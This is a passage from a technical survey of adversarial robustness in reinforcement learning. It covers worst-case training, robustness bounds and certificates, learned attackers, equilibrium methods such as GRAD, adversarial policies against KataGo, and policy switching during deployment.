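where ordinary Q-learning would use the highest value among all actions. Suppose the robot can enter a narrow corridor, where its usual next move is worth 10 but a false reading could make it choose one worth −2. It can also enter a wide corridor, where its usual move is worth 8 and the worst inducible one is worth 7. If the episode ends after that move, γ = 0.9 and entering either corridor earns nothing, the ordinary values are 9 for narrow and 7.2 for wide. The worst-case values are −1.8 and 6.3. WocaR-RL trains the policy on both. With a weight of 0.5 on the worst case, narrow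 scores 9 − 0.9 = 8.1 and wide scores 7.2 + 3.15 = 10.35, so the robot learns to take the wide corridor.

The original method also includes a penalty like SA-Reg, multiplied in each state by the difference between the highest and lowest action-values. This gives the most weight to states where a wrong action can reduce the return most, which are also the states a well-timed attacker would pick.

WocaR-RL doesn't need to train an attacker, because its second network learns from transitions the agent has already collected. On Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, it needed about half as many training steps as RADIAL or methods that train an attacker alongside the agent. In the Atari game BankHeist at ε = 3/255, agents with SA-Reg, RADIAL and WocaR-RL scored about the same under the attack that looks for any change of action (1,176, 1,176 and 1,214). Under PA-AD, a learned attack that aims to lower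 the total return, they scored 489, 508 and 754. This supports the argument about the bomb, because steadiness at each step was enough against an attacker that only tried to change actions but much less effective against one that planned ahead.

### One bound behind the penalties

Andam and colleagues connected the three methods in 2026. Let J(π) be a policy's expected return without an attack and J(π_wc) its return under the worst attack. They prove that

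J(π) − J(π_wc) ≤ α · (average total-variation distance), with α = 2·max|R| / (1 − γ)².

The distance compares the policy's action probabilities in each state with and without the attack, and is averaged over the states that the unattacked policy visits. Zhang and colleagues had published a similar bound with a small error in α. For γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, their formula gives α = 19,802, while the corrected one gives 20,000. Averaging over states is a larger improvement than this correction, since the older bound used only the most sensitive state.

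With these numbers, returns lie between −100 and 100, so one wrong action can lower the return by at most 200. The discounted sum gives weight to about 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps, so α is roughly 200 × 100 = 20,000.

An average distance of 0.002 guarantees a loss of at most 40 points. At 0.01, the guaranteed maximum is 200 points, which no policy can exceed anyway, so the bound is informative only below 0.01. This threshold is 1 − γ, regardless of the size of the rewards. A distance of 0.01 lets an attacker change about one action in 100, or about one within the agent's effective time horizon, and in the worst possible task one wrong action is enough to ruin the outcome. For a single motor command drawn from a normal distribution, the same distance corresponds to shifting the mean by about 2.5% of a standard deviation. The bound gives a reason to reduce the distance, but it is little help in predicting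 how a particular robot will perform under attack.

Andam and colleagues derive a two-part bound for RADIAL. The first part measures how much worse the attacker-induced actions are in the states the agent normally visits, and RADIAL's loss reduces this part. The second part, a multiple of the SA-Reg distance, accounts for the attack leading the agent into different states. This explains why adding SA-Reg should make RADIAL work better.

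Their bound for WocaR-RL also contains the SA-Reg distance. The bound's other term is the negative of the gap J(π) − J(π_wc), so the inequality is gap ≤ −gap + 2α · distance. Moving the gap to the left and halving both sides gives the SA-Reg bound again. The WocaR-RL bound is correct, but it offers no separate reason why learning worst-case values should help.

### Setting the penalty weight from a tolerated loss

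Researchers normally choose the penalty weight λ by trial and error and keep it fixed. Andam and colleagues instead let the user state a tolerated loss, as a fraction η of the nominal return, and adjust λ during training. They call the approach RaC, for "robustness as a constraint". After each batch of experience, the algorithm estimates an upper bound C on the loss under attack and updates

λ ← max(0, λ + step size · (C − η·|J|)).

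If the estimated loss exceeds the tolerance, λ rises and training puts more weight on robustness. If the estimate is below the tolerance, λ falls. RaC-SA takes C from the SA-Reg bound and RaC-Radial takes it from the RADIAL bound. A third version, RaC-Mono, has no tolerance and instead requires that the worst-case return not fall from one update to the next.

The practical algorithm loses the theory's guarantee because it drops the terms for how much the policy changes between updates and replaces the largest possible reward with the largest in the current batch. The bound is also very strict. With a nominal return of 50 and the α of 20,000 from above, a tolerance of 20% requires an average distance below 10/20,000 = 0.0005. If training never brings the distance that low, λ rises to its upper limit and then works like a fixed weight. Andam and colleagues choose that limit by trial and error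 from four values.

Eight training methods were tested against three families of learned attack, with 2,328 attackers for each policy. The table gives the nominal return, then the lowest of the three attacked returns.

| Training method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
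| RADIAL + SA-Reg | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| WocaR-RL + SA-Reg | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |

Adding SA-Reg raised the return of RADIAL and WocaR-RL under attack on every task. The very low scores for WocaR-RL alone are for a version without its own steadiness penalty, so "WocaR-RL + SA-Reg" is closer to the method that Liang and colleagues proposed. A RaC method had the highest return under attack on each task, but no single one was best on all of them, and some margins were small compared with the variation between episodes. In Walker2d, RaC-Radial led WocaR-RL + SA-Reg by 200 points, while the standard deviation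 between episodes was more than 1,300. In Hopper, even the best of the eight methods lost 43% of its return when attacked.

The tolerance is another setting that needs tuning. The next table shows returns at three tolerances under one of the three attack families.

| Task and method | 10% tolerated | 20% tolerated | 50% tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, RaC-SA | 4,476 | 4,435 | 4,802 |
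| HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial | 888 | 4,680 | 3,769 |
| Hopper, RaC-SA | 1,057 | 1,226 | 610 |
| Hopper, RaC-Radial | 1,396 | 1,526 | 1,151 |
| Walker2d, RaC-SA | 4,858 | 4,564 | 1,679 |
| Walker2d, RaC-Radial | 4,849 | 4,783 | 3,599 |

A tolerance of 20% was the most consistent choice. A stricter one can backfire, as it did for RaC-Radial in HalfCheetah, and 50% was usually too loose. The full comparison of eight methods used the best tolerance for each task, which favours the RaC methods somewhat. The tolerance doesn't predict how much return a policy actually loses. RaC-SA lost 53% in Hopper with a tolerance of 20%, but only 4% in HalfCheetah with a tolerance of 50%.

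### Certificates

Output bounds can prove that no attack within ε would change a particular action. Zhang and colleagues trained DQN agents with SA-Reg and convex relaxation and, at ε = 1/255, could prove this for 100% of actions in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner. If every action in an episode has a proof, the attacker can't change the return. A Pong agent trained with a gradient search instead of convex relaxation also kept its perfect score under attack, but none of its actions had a proof. A missing proof may therefore reflect loose bounds rather than a weakness in the agent.

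A single unproven action invalidates the argument for the whole episode, since it may lead to states the agent would never otherwise visit. At BankHeist's rate, 1,000 steps would include about 16 unproven actions. A defender could follow every path the attacker might force, but even two possible actions at each of 16 steps produce 2¹⁶ = 65,536 paths. Oikarinen and colleagues tried this exhaustive search on 80 frames of Freeway. They also proposed a much faster shortcut that follows only the worst-looking action at each step. It usually gave the same result as the full search, but it can't serve as a certificate because it overestimated the worst-case return in a few episodes.

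Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem by certifying the total return directly. Their agent adds random noise to every observation before the policy sees it, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The attacker has one budget B for the whole episode. If δ_t is the perturbation at step t and ‖δ_t‖ its length, the rule is

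√(‖δ_1‖² + ‖δ_2‖² + …) ≤ B.

If the noisy agent succeeds with probability p when nobody attacks, then under any such attack it succeeds with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. "Success" can mean winning a point or reaching any chosen score. With p = 0.95, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.645. If B equals σ, the guarantee is Φ(0.645) = 74%. If B is twice σ, it drops to 36%.

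This guarantee holds however the attacker spreads the budget over time. With B = 1, the attacker can make one perturbation of length 1, make 100 perturbations of length 0.1, or wait for the critical moment and use whatever is left. The noise from all the steps can be treated as one long list of random numbers, whose centre the attacker shifts by a total distance of at most B. Normal noise with equal spread looks the same in every direction, so only the total distance matters. An attacker who reacts to earlier noise complicates this argument, because the shifted noise no longer has a normal distribution. The main theoretical result of Kumar and colleagues is that reacting doesn't help, because the guarantee is the same as if the attacker spent the whole budget on one number in the first observation. The guarantee also holds for agents with memory and for tasks that aren't Markov decision processes.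 No better formula exists without extra assumptions about the task, because in some tasks an attacker can push the success rate down to exactly this value.

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on CartPole, Mountain Car, Freeway and a one-point version of Pong. On CartPole and Pong, the smoothed agents' guaranteed performance was higher than the measured performance of undefended agents under attack. The smoothed agents did much better under attack than guaranteed, but the attack may have been weak because noisy agents are difficult to attack.

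Each certificate took 10,000 episodes, because the defender has to estimate p by playing. For tasks with graded scores, 10,000 episodes give an estimate of the distribution of returns to within about 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence, while 100 episodes would leave a margin of nearly 14 points. More noise allows a larger B but makes the task harder, which lowers p.

Long tasks are also a problem. Kumar and colleagues report that the guarantees didn't extend well to a full game of Pong. An attacker who changes all 7,056 pixels of each new frame by 1/255 makes a perturbation of length 84/255 ≈ 0.33 per frame. Over the roughly 100 frames of a single point, that adds up to B = 0.33·√100 ≈ 3.3. For B/σ = 1, the noise would need a standard deviation more than three times the full range from black to white, which would leave the image unusable for any policy. Smoothing can certify an agent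 against a few sizeable perturbations or many tiny ones, but not against the small changes to every frame used in most Atari experiments.

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) certifies both single actions and total reward. To certify actions, it smooths the action-value estimates in each state. To certify total reward over a fixed number of steps, it either adds noise to the whole run or combines the per-state guarantees with an adaptive search, which gives tighter bounds. The paper uses this framework to compare existing defences on two Atari games, CartPole and simulated highway driving.

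## Training against attackers that learn

A penalty on sensitivity makes a policy steadier, but the policy can still follow a plan that one small error would ruin. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* illustrates this with an agent that crosses a grid to reach a target worth 1 point and loses 1 point whenever it hits a trap. The agent looks up its actions in a table, so the attack does not exploit a neural network. The attacker can only shift the agent's observed position by one cell, but this is enough to send it into a trap repeatedly. A defender can prepare the agent by training it against an attacker that is also learning.

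### Alternating training

The defender first freezes the agent and trains an attacker against it. At each step, the attacker sees the true state, chooses a perturbation within the budget and receives the negative of the agent's reward. Because the agent is frozen, the attacker's task is an ordinary Markov decision process, and any standard algorithm can train the attacker. This attack, called SA-RL, needs many runs of the agent but not its weights.

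In Ant, an undefended PPO agent earned a return of 5,687 without an attack, 268 under the strongest earlier attack and −872 under SA-RL. In HalfCheetah, the three returns were 7,117, 489 and −660. The earlier attack made the robots stop, while SA-RL made them move backwards.

Next, the defender freezes the attacker and trains the agent. This step is harder than training the attacker because the agent no longer sees the true state. The agent may be able to infer the robot's position from a series of readings and past actions, but not from one false reading. In the grid example, a policy with eight internal memory states avoided almost all of the harm. The full method, ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), therefore works best with an LSTM, a type of neural network that remembers earlier inputs. ATLA trains the attacker and the agent with PPO and switches between them after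 every update.

The table gives the nominal return, then the lowest return under six kinds of attack. Each entry comes from the median of 21 agents. SA-PPO is PPO with the SA-Reg penalty.

| Training method | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
| PPO with memory | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,696 / −513 | 5,609 / −886 |
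| SA-PPO | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
| ATLA without memory | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
| ATLA with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
| ATLA with memory + SA-Reg | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

Memory alone had little effect. ATLA without memory did worse under attack than SA-PPO on all four tasks, although the paper's text describes it as better on Hopper and Walker2d. Combining ATLA, memory and SA-Reg gave the highest return under attack on every task, which suggests that the SA-Reg penalty and training against an attacker correct different weaknesses. Strengthening the penalty did not replace training against an attacker. In Hopper, the largest weight tried reduced SA-PPO's return without an attack to 1,436 and still left its return under attack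 below ATLA's.

An SA-RL attacker has to choose an error for every sensor reading, and the version of Ant in these tests had 111 readings. The PA-AD attack, from *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), splits this work between a learned "director" and an "actor". The director picks the direction in which to push the agent's action, which takes only eight numbers for Ant. The actor then calculates the false observation that pushes the action that way. The actor needs no training, but it does need access to the agent's network. ATLA with this attacker is called PA-ATLA.

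### Why the agent may only beat the last attacker

In alternating training, the agent practises only against the current attacker. Suppose a robot can brace to the left or right and an attacker can push it from either side, with these returns for the robot:

| | Push from the left | Push from the right |
|---|---|---|
| Brace left | 90 | 10 |
| Brace right | 30 | 70 |

If the robot braces left, the attacker learns to push from the right. The robot then learns to brace right, the attacker changes sides, and the robot goes back to bracing left. Training never settles, and whichever policy the robot has when it stops, a new attacker can limit its score to 10 or 30 points.

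In *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) point out that common forms of adversarial training can fail to converge in this way. They also cite experiments in which retraining an agent against one attacker made it weaker against others.

### GRAD

GRAD, by Liang and colleagues, avoids this problem by keeping old agents and attackers. It adapts a general method for solving large games called policy space response oracles (PSRO), which works as follows:

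1. Start with a small population of agents and one of attackers. Play every agent against every attacker and record the average returns in a payoff table.
2. Calculate an equilibrium, meaning a mixture for each side that it can't improve by changing its own probabilities. In the bracing example, the robot braces left one third of the time and the attacker pushes from each side half the time. The robot then averages 50 points against either push.
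3. Train a new agent against the mixture of attackers, and a new attacker against the mixture of agents. These are called best responses.
4. Add both to the populations, fill in the missing entries in the table and calculate a new equilibrium. Repeat until neither side's best response brings a meaningful gain.

Suppose the new agent in step 3 learns a wide stance that earns 65 against either push. If the new attacker finds nothing better than the two old pushes, the next equilibrium uses the wide stance every time, and the robot's guaranteed return rises from 50 to 65. If the final equilibrium is still a mixture of policies, the owner picks one at random and must hide the choice from the attacker.

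Liang and colleagues prove that GRAD reaches an approximate equilibrium in tasks with a fixed length and a finite number of actions. Each round that doesn't reach one must add at least one new policy, and there are finitely many to add. But that number can be enormous. With two actions and 20 states, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, policies that always choose the same action in a given state. The proof doesn't cover the simulated robots, because their actions are continuous.

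The experiments used all five MuJoCo tasks. Liang and colleagues trained ten agents per setting with different random seeds, reported the median agent, and trained new attackers from scratch against each finished agent. The coupling limit between steps was usually ε/5. Under coupled observation attacks, GRAD's return was on average 45% higher than the strongest competing method's, and its nominal return was similar. One competing method, a version of PA-ATLA, was also trained against coupled attackers, so that training doesn't fully explain GRAD's higher return.

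GRAD also did well when the attacker changed actions. In Humanoid, it led by 17% under uncoupled action attacks and by 40% under coupled ones. Under mixed attacks, where the attacker could change both the observation and the action at every step, GRAD had the highest return on all five tasks. It led by more than 20% in Humanoid when the mixed attacks were uncoupled. When they were coupled, it led by at least 10% on every task and by about 30% on several.

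Most of these results appear only as charts, but Liang and colleagues give exact returns for one variation, in which the coupling limit applies to the average of the last ten perturbations.

| Task | PA-ATLA | WocaR-RL | GRAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,334 | 2,256 | 2,869 |
| Walker2d | 2,137 | 2,619 | 3,134 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,669 | 4,228 | 4,439 |
| Ant | 2,689 | 3,229 | 3,617 |
| Humanoid | 1,573 | 2,017 | 2,736 |

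Here GRAD's lead over the better competing method is 19% on average, ranging from 5% in HalfCheetah to 36% in Humanoid. Longer training may explain some of this lead. GRAD agents trained for 10 million steps on the three smaller robots and 20 million on Ant and Humanoid, while ATLA agents trained for 2 million or 10 million, depending on how hard the task was. A GRAD run took about 20 hours on one V100 graphics processor for the smaller robots and about 40 hours for the larger ones.

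GRAD was less successful against a change in the robot's body. When Liang and colleagues restricted the range of a motor in HalfCheetah's back leg, GRAD's return fell from 6,047 to 1,369. Two methods designed to handle changes in physics scored even lower, at 1,143 and 768.

### What coupled attacks reveal about the attackers

Liang and colleagues report that coupled attacks often did more damage to older defences than uncoupled ones. Since the best uncoupled attack does at least as much harm as the best coupled one, the uncoupled attackers in those comparisons weren't optimal.

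One of their experiments supports this conclusion. They attacked a WocaR-RL agent with different coupling limits, and the most damaging attacks had a limit of 0.02. When they loosened the limit further, the agent's return rose. A looser limit still allows every earlier attack, so against ideal attackers the return could only have fallen or stayed level. The training process had therefore failed to find attacks that were already known to exist.

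Published returns under "the strongest" uncoupled attack can therefore be too high. An easy improvement is to include coupled attackers in every test of an uncoupled threat and report the lowest return. GRAD's return stayed about level as the limit loosened. A robust agent would produce this pattern, but so could an attack search that failed at every limit.

### Attacks that leave the task solvable

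An attacker can also be too strong for the agent to learn from. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge. In an open field, an agent can lose nearly all of its sensor data for a while and still recover. On the bridge, the same attack makes crossing impossible no matter how long the agent trains. The agent should learn to take a slightly longer way round if there is one, but otherwise it stops receiving the rewards it needs to improve. However, an attack weak enough to let it cross the bridge teaches it very little in the field.

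*When Actions Disappear* (2026) gives an example of attacks that agents can't overcome by training against them. In small poker games, a learned attacker took away some of a player's actions, and the player didn't recover even with three times as much training under attack.

Schott and colleagues adjust the strength of the attack to the situation. Let Q_nom be the best return an agent could earn after a given action without an attack, and Q_worst the best it could earn under the strongest allowed attack. An attack is α-reward-preserving if an agent that adapts to it can still earn at least

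Q_worst + α · (Q_nom − Q_worst).

If Q_nom is 10, Q_worst is 2 and α is 0.6, the agent must still be able to achieve a value of at least 2 + 0.6·(10 − 2) = 6.8 under attack. Only a weak perturbation meets this requirement on the bridge, but even a strong one meets it in the field.

The value of α also determines how cautious the agent is. If the attacks stay close to the limit, the agent prefers a safer route when its gain in worst-case return is more than α/(1 − α) times its loss in nominal return. For α = 0.6 the factor is 1.5, so the agent gives up 10 points of nominal return only if the worst case improves by more than 15. An owner who expected attacks in 40% of episodes and wanted the highest average return would make the same choice. This only works if the maximum attack strength is set sensibly. If the strongest attack could remove all reward on every route, no route would be safer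 than another and the agent would keep to its usual one.

Nobody knows Q_nom or Q_worst for a simulated robot, so the method trains networks to estimate the return at different attack strengths. It uses a slowly updated copy of the agent in place of the ideal policy. At each step, it checks 40 strengths and finds the largest that meets the limit. It then draws the actual strength at random, usually below that value but sometimes well above it, and uses a gradient to calculate the direction of the perturbation.

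Schott and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah by taking an agent that could already run and training it for another 30 million steps under attack. Agents trained at one fixed strength were robust around that strength but not at much weaker or stronger ones. Training at random strengths gave broader protection. With α = 0.6, the agent did better than with random strengths at every level of attack, including no attack. This would help a defender who doesn't know how strong an attack will be, but the evidence so far is limited to one robot, three random seeds and attacks on observations. The main comparison also used gradient attacks, which are typically weaker than learned ones such as SA-RL.

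### Attacks on actions

Older defences against altered actions train the agent alongside an attacker that either blends its own action into the agent's (NR-MDP) or replaces the agent's action with a fixed probability (PR-MDP). Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, do without the attacker. They train a second network to estimate a worst-case action-value Q_adv, with the target

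r + γ · (lowest Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ) over all changes δ of size at most ε),

where a′ is the action the policy would choose next. WocaR-RL uses a similar estimate for false observations. A gradient search finds the worst δ, so the method needs no extra experience from the environment. Applied exactly, this update converges to the policy's true value under the strongest action attacker.

The policy then learns from a weighted mixture of the ordinary and worst-case estimates. Changing the network's weights to improve one estimate sometimes makes the other worse. When this happens, the version for TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions, removes the conflicting part of each change. The table gives nominal returns for TD3 agents, followed by returns under the most damaging of four attacks. For the older methods, Nie and colleagues report the better of the two in each case.

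| Task | TD3 | TD3 with random action noise | NR-MDP or PR-MDP | New method (OA-TD3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 / 719 | 5,330 / 2,130 | 705 / 56 | 6,228 / 2,853 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 / 740 | 3,830 / 1,064 | 2,616 / 1,070 | 4,725 / 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 / 621 | 2,887 / 778 | 2,865 / 806 | 3,618 / 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 / 2,941 | 11,167 / 2,902 | 1,461 / 676 | 12,088 / 3,228 |

OA-TD3 most clearly improved nominal return, which rose on every task, whereas the older methods lost 85% of it in HalfCheetah. Random noise also raised nominal return in HalfCheetah, so part of the gain may come from trying a wider range of actions in training. Under the strongest attack, OA-TD3 has a large advantage only in Ant. In HalfCheetah, it beat the undefended agent by 287 points, with standard errors above 400. On the other three tasks, it still lost about three quarters of its nominal return.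 The PPO version did better in Hopper, where it raised the lowest return under attack from 1,473 to 2,575.

### Attacks through another agent's behaviour

An attacker can act through another agent in the environment, and researchers call that agent's learned behaviour an adversarial policy. According to Liu and colleagues, earlier attackers of this kind defeated agents trained by self-play (against copies of themselves) while using less than 3% as many training steps as those agents.

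Liu and colleagues also consider attackers with only partial control. At each step, the other agent follows the attacker's policy with probability p and its normal policy otherwise. For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the victim's return can fall by at most 2p/(1 − γ)². Like the SA-Reg bound, this bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, it is informative only if the attacker has control less than 0.5% of the time.

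Partial control is also harder to notice. In RoboSumo, a simulated wrestling match between robots, Liu and colleagues compared attackers with p = 0.2 and p = 1 that won equally often. The attacker with p = 0.2 changed the victim's observations much less.

Their defence lets the attacker learn much faster than the victim. Suppose the robot in the bracing example braces left with probability 0.8. A fast attacker soon learns to push from the right, which holds the robot to an average of 0.8·10 + 0.2·70 = 22 points. The robot responds by bracing left slightly less often, and the attacker adapts again before the robot's strategy has changed much. The robot's guaranteed return rises until it braces left one third of the time and averages 50. If it braces left less often than that, the attacker switches sides, and the robot learns to brace left more often again. The robot ends up close to the equilibrium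 mixture from step 2 of GRAD, without storing any populations.

Liu and colleagues prove that the victim's robustness, averaged over training, comes within any chosen margin δ of the best possible. In the proof, the attacker's learning rate is proportional to δ⁴ and the victim's to δ⁸, so for δ = 0.1 the attacker would learn about 10,000 times faster, ignoring constant factors. The proof applies to policies stored as tables, not to neural networks. Because the guarantee is for the average, the defender deploys a policy picked at random from all those produced during training.

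In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the worst attacker can be calculated exactly. Victims in this game were less exploitable when the attacker learned sufficiently faster than they did. In RoboSumo, the victim's score swung widely when both agents learned at the same speed, but settled quickly when their speeds differed. New attackers also scored lower against the victim from different-speed training than against victims from equal-speed training, self-play or fictitious play, which trains against an average of past opponents. This held for p = 0.3, 0.7 and 1.

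### Newly trained attackers against Go programs

KataGo is an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attackers that won more than 97% of games against it, even when it searched deeply enough to be superhuman. Training them took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and the attackers lose to amateurs. The most effective strategy, the cyclic attack, exploits KataGo's misjudgement of groups of stones that form a closed loop. The attacker surrounds such a group and captures it before KataGo recognizes the danger.

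Beginners can easily learn to defend against this attack, so one might expect a superhuman program to learn the defence too. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each. The attackers could run the defended network on any position but couldn't see its weights.

KataGo's developer had already introduced the first defence in December 2022, starting a small share of the program's practice games, initially 0.08%, from positions typical of the cyclic attack. For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained the attacker and the victim for nine rounds, with the victim playing 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision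 transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

The table gives the new attackers' win rates. "Visits" measure how much the defended program searches before each move, and 64 visits are enough to make KataGo superhuman. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the project by the research institute FAR.AI.

| Defended program | New attacker | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
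|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Same cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
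| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defences failed against new attackers, although the first two worked well against the attacks they had trained on. The December 2023 version of KataGo never lost to the original attacker. In the nine-round experiment, each victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the previous attacker and usually beat all the earlier ones. But an attacker trained separately, with less than 5% of the final victim's compute, won 81% of games at 512 visits.

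Most of the new attacks were variations on the cyclic attack, with loops of a different size or different stones inside. These differences are minor to a human, but the networks' defence against one variation didn't carry over to the next. The gift attack was a new kind of attack that induces KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, after which a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing. KataGo's developer added examples of this attack and of a newer cyclic one to the training in February 2024, but the May 2024 version still lost 56% of its games to the next attacker.

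Training did increase the compute needed to attack successfully. The separate attacker still won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits after 1,401 GPU-days, while the original attacker had quickly learned to beat undefended KataGo at high visit counts. But in the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them, which limits how many attacks a defender can train against.

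In Go, training on known attacks gave little protection against unknown ones. Small perturbations may be easier to defend against, since a Go attacker can make any legal move while an attacker on a robot's sensors has to stay within ε. GRAD's results give this idea some support, because its agents trained against coupled attackers but also did better than their rivals against uncoupled ones. However, the observation attackers in both its training and its tests relied on PA-AD. Researchers found the failures in Go by repeatedly training new attackers from different starting points, and few robot defences have faced such a persistent search.

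Tseng and colleagues suggest trying PSRO, the method behind GRAD, because it might discover attacks like the cyclic one during training. They also suggest changing the defended program while it is in use, because all of their attackers practised against a frozen copy, and a changing one would be harder to learn to beat.

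## Switching between policies during deployment

A defender who has trained several policies can track how well each one performs during deployment and run the better ones more often. The defender then doesn't have to guess the strength of an attack in advance. This matters because, as Schott and colleagues found, an agent trained at one attack strength copes poorly with much weaker or stronger attacks. *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, by Liu and colleagues, presents the most fully developed version, PROTECTED (pre-training non-dominated policies towards online adaptation), which defends against false observations. PROTECTED builds a small set of policies in training and draws one of them at the start of each episode in deployment. During deployment it changes only the probability of drawing each policy, not the networks' weights.

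### Building the set

A policy is not worth storing if some mixture of the others does at least as well against every attacker. Liu and colleagues call such a policy dominated. In the earlier example, policy A earns 100 without an attack and 30 under attack, and policy B earns 70 and 50. A policy that earns 80 and 35 is dominated, because running A in half the episodes and B in the other half averages 85 and 40. A policy D that earns 90 and 45 is not dominated, because if the attacker strikes in 60% of episodes, D averages 63, while A and B each average 58 and so does any mixture of them.

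The search adds one policy at a time. If J(π, ν) is the expected return of policy π under attacker ν, the next policy is the one that achieves

max over π, min over mixtures ω of the old policies, max over ν of [J(π, ν) − average of J(π′, ν) for π′ drawn from ω].

This is the policy with the largest lead over the old set when the old policies are mixed to keep its lead as small as possible. For D, that lead is 5 points, because an equal mixture of A and B limits D's lead to 5 points both with and without an attack.

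Nobody can solve this exactly for neural networks. Liu and colleagues therefore train the new policy together with an attacker, repeating three steps:

1. Play the old policies against the current attacker and find the one with the highest return.
2. Adjust the attacker, using PA-AD, to widen the new policy's lead over that old policy.
3. Adjust the new policy, using PPO, to raise its return against the attacker.

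This attacker looks for conditions that the old policies handle badly and the new one can handle well, whereas attackers in ordinary adversarial training try to minimize the agent's return. The search can stop when the new policy's lead over the old ones drops below a chosen threshold δ. To save time, each policy after the first starts as a copy of the previous one and trains for half as many steps as the first.

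### Learning which policy to run

During deployment, PROTECTED uses EXP3, a standard algorithm for bandit problems. In a bandit problem, a gambler repeatedly picks one of several slot machines and sees only that machine's payout. Here the policies are the machines, and each episode is one play.

All policies start with equal probability. Let ω_t(π) be the probability of drawing policy π in episode t, and R_t the total reward in that episode. EXP3 gives each policy the reward estimate

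R̂_t(π) = R_t / ω_t(π) if π ran in episode t, and 0 if it didn't.

The probability of drawing π next time is proportional to

exp(η · (R̂_1(π) + … + R̂_t(π))),

where η is a learning rate. Dividing by ω_t(π) corrects for some policies running less often than others. A policy that would earn 50 and runs with probability 0.1 gets an estimate of 500 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, which averages 50.

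Suppose the agent chooses between policies A and B under a constant attack, with returns rescaled to 0.3 and 0.5 and η = 0.1. If A runs first, its estimate is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.515. Any positive reward raises the probability of the policy that earned it, even if the other policy would have earned more. If B runs next, its estimate is 0.5/0.485 = 1.03, and its probability rises to 0.511. B's total estimated return grows faster on average, so over many episodes the agent comes to choose B most of the time.

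### What the regret bound guarantees

The bound limits the agent's regret against the best single policy in hindsight. Suppose an episode has H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each, so that the maximum return is H. With K policies and T episodes, Liu and colleagues show that the average expected regret per episode is at most

2H·√(K·log K / T) + Gap.

The first term is the reward lost while finding out which policy in the set works best. Gap is the set's optimality gap, the largest amount, across all attackers, by which any policy could outperform the best one in the set.

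For K = 5 and T = 800, K·log K is about 8.05 (using the natural logarithm), and √(8.05/800) is about 0.10. The first term is therefore about 0.20·H, or 20% of the maximum return. Reducing it to 10% takes four times as many episodes, and for fewer than 33 episodes the bound exceeds H and is uninformative. A larger set of policies can reduce the gap but takes longer to explore. After 800 episodes, the first term is 13% of H for three policies and 26% for seven.

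A defender might prefer to compete with the best of all possible policies rather than the best in a fixed set. Liu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee, against every attacker, total regret that is both sublinear in T and polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps. Sublinear regret grows more slowly than T, so the average per episode shrinks to zero.

The proof uses a problem that works like a combination lock. The agent makes H moves, each left or right, and earns 1 point at the end if all of them were correct. An agent that sees the true state can tell when it makes its first wrong move, so it can work out the combination one move at a time. If an attacker shows it the same blank picture at every step, it learns only at the end whether the whole sequence was right. With H = 20, there are over a million sequences to try. The result holds even if the attacker has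 only one false state available for each true one. It may not hold for robots when ε is small, since the false state must then be close to the true one and close states behave alike, but Liu and colleagues leave that question open.

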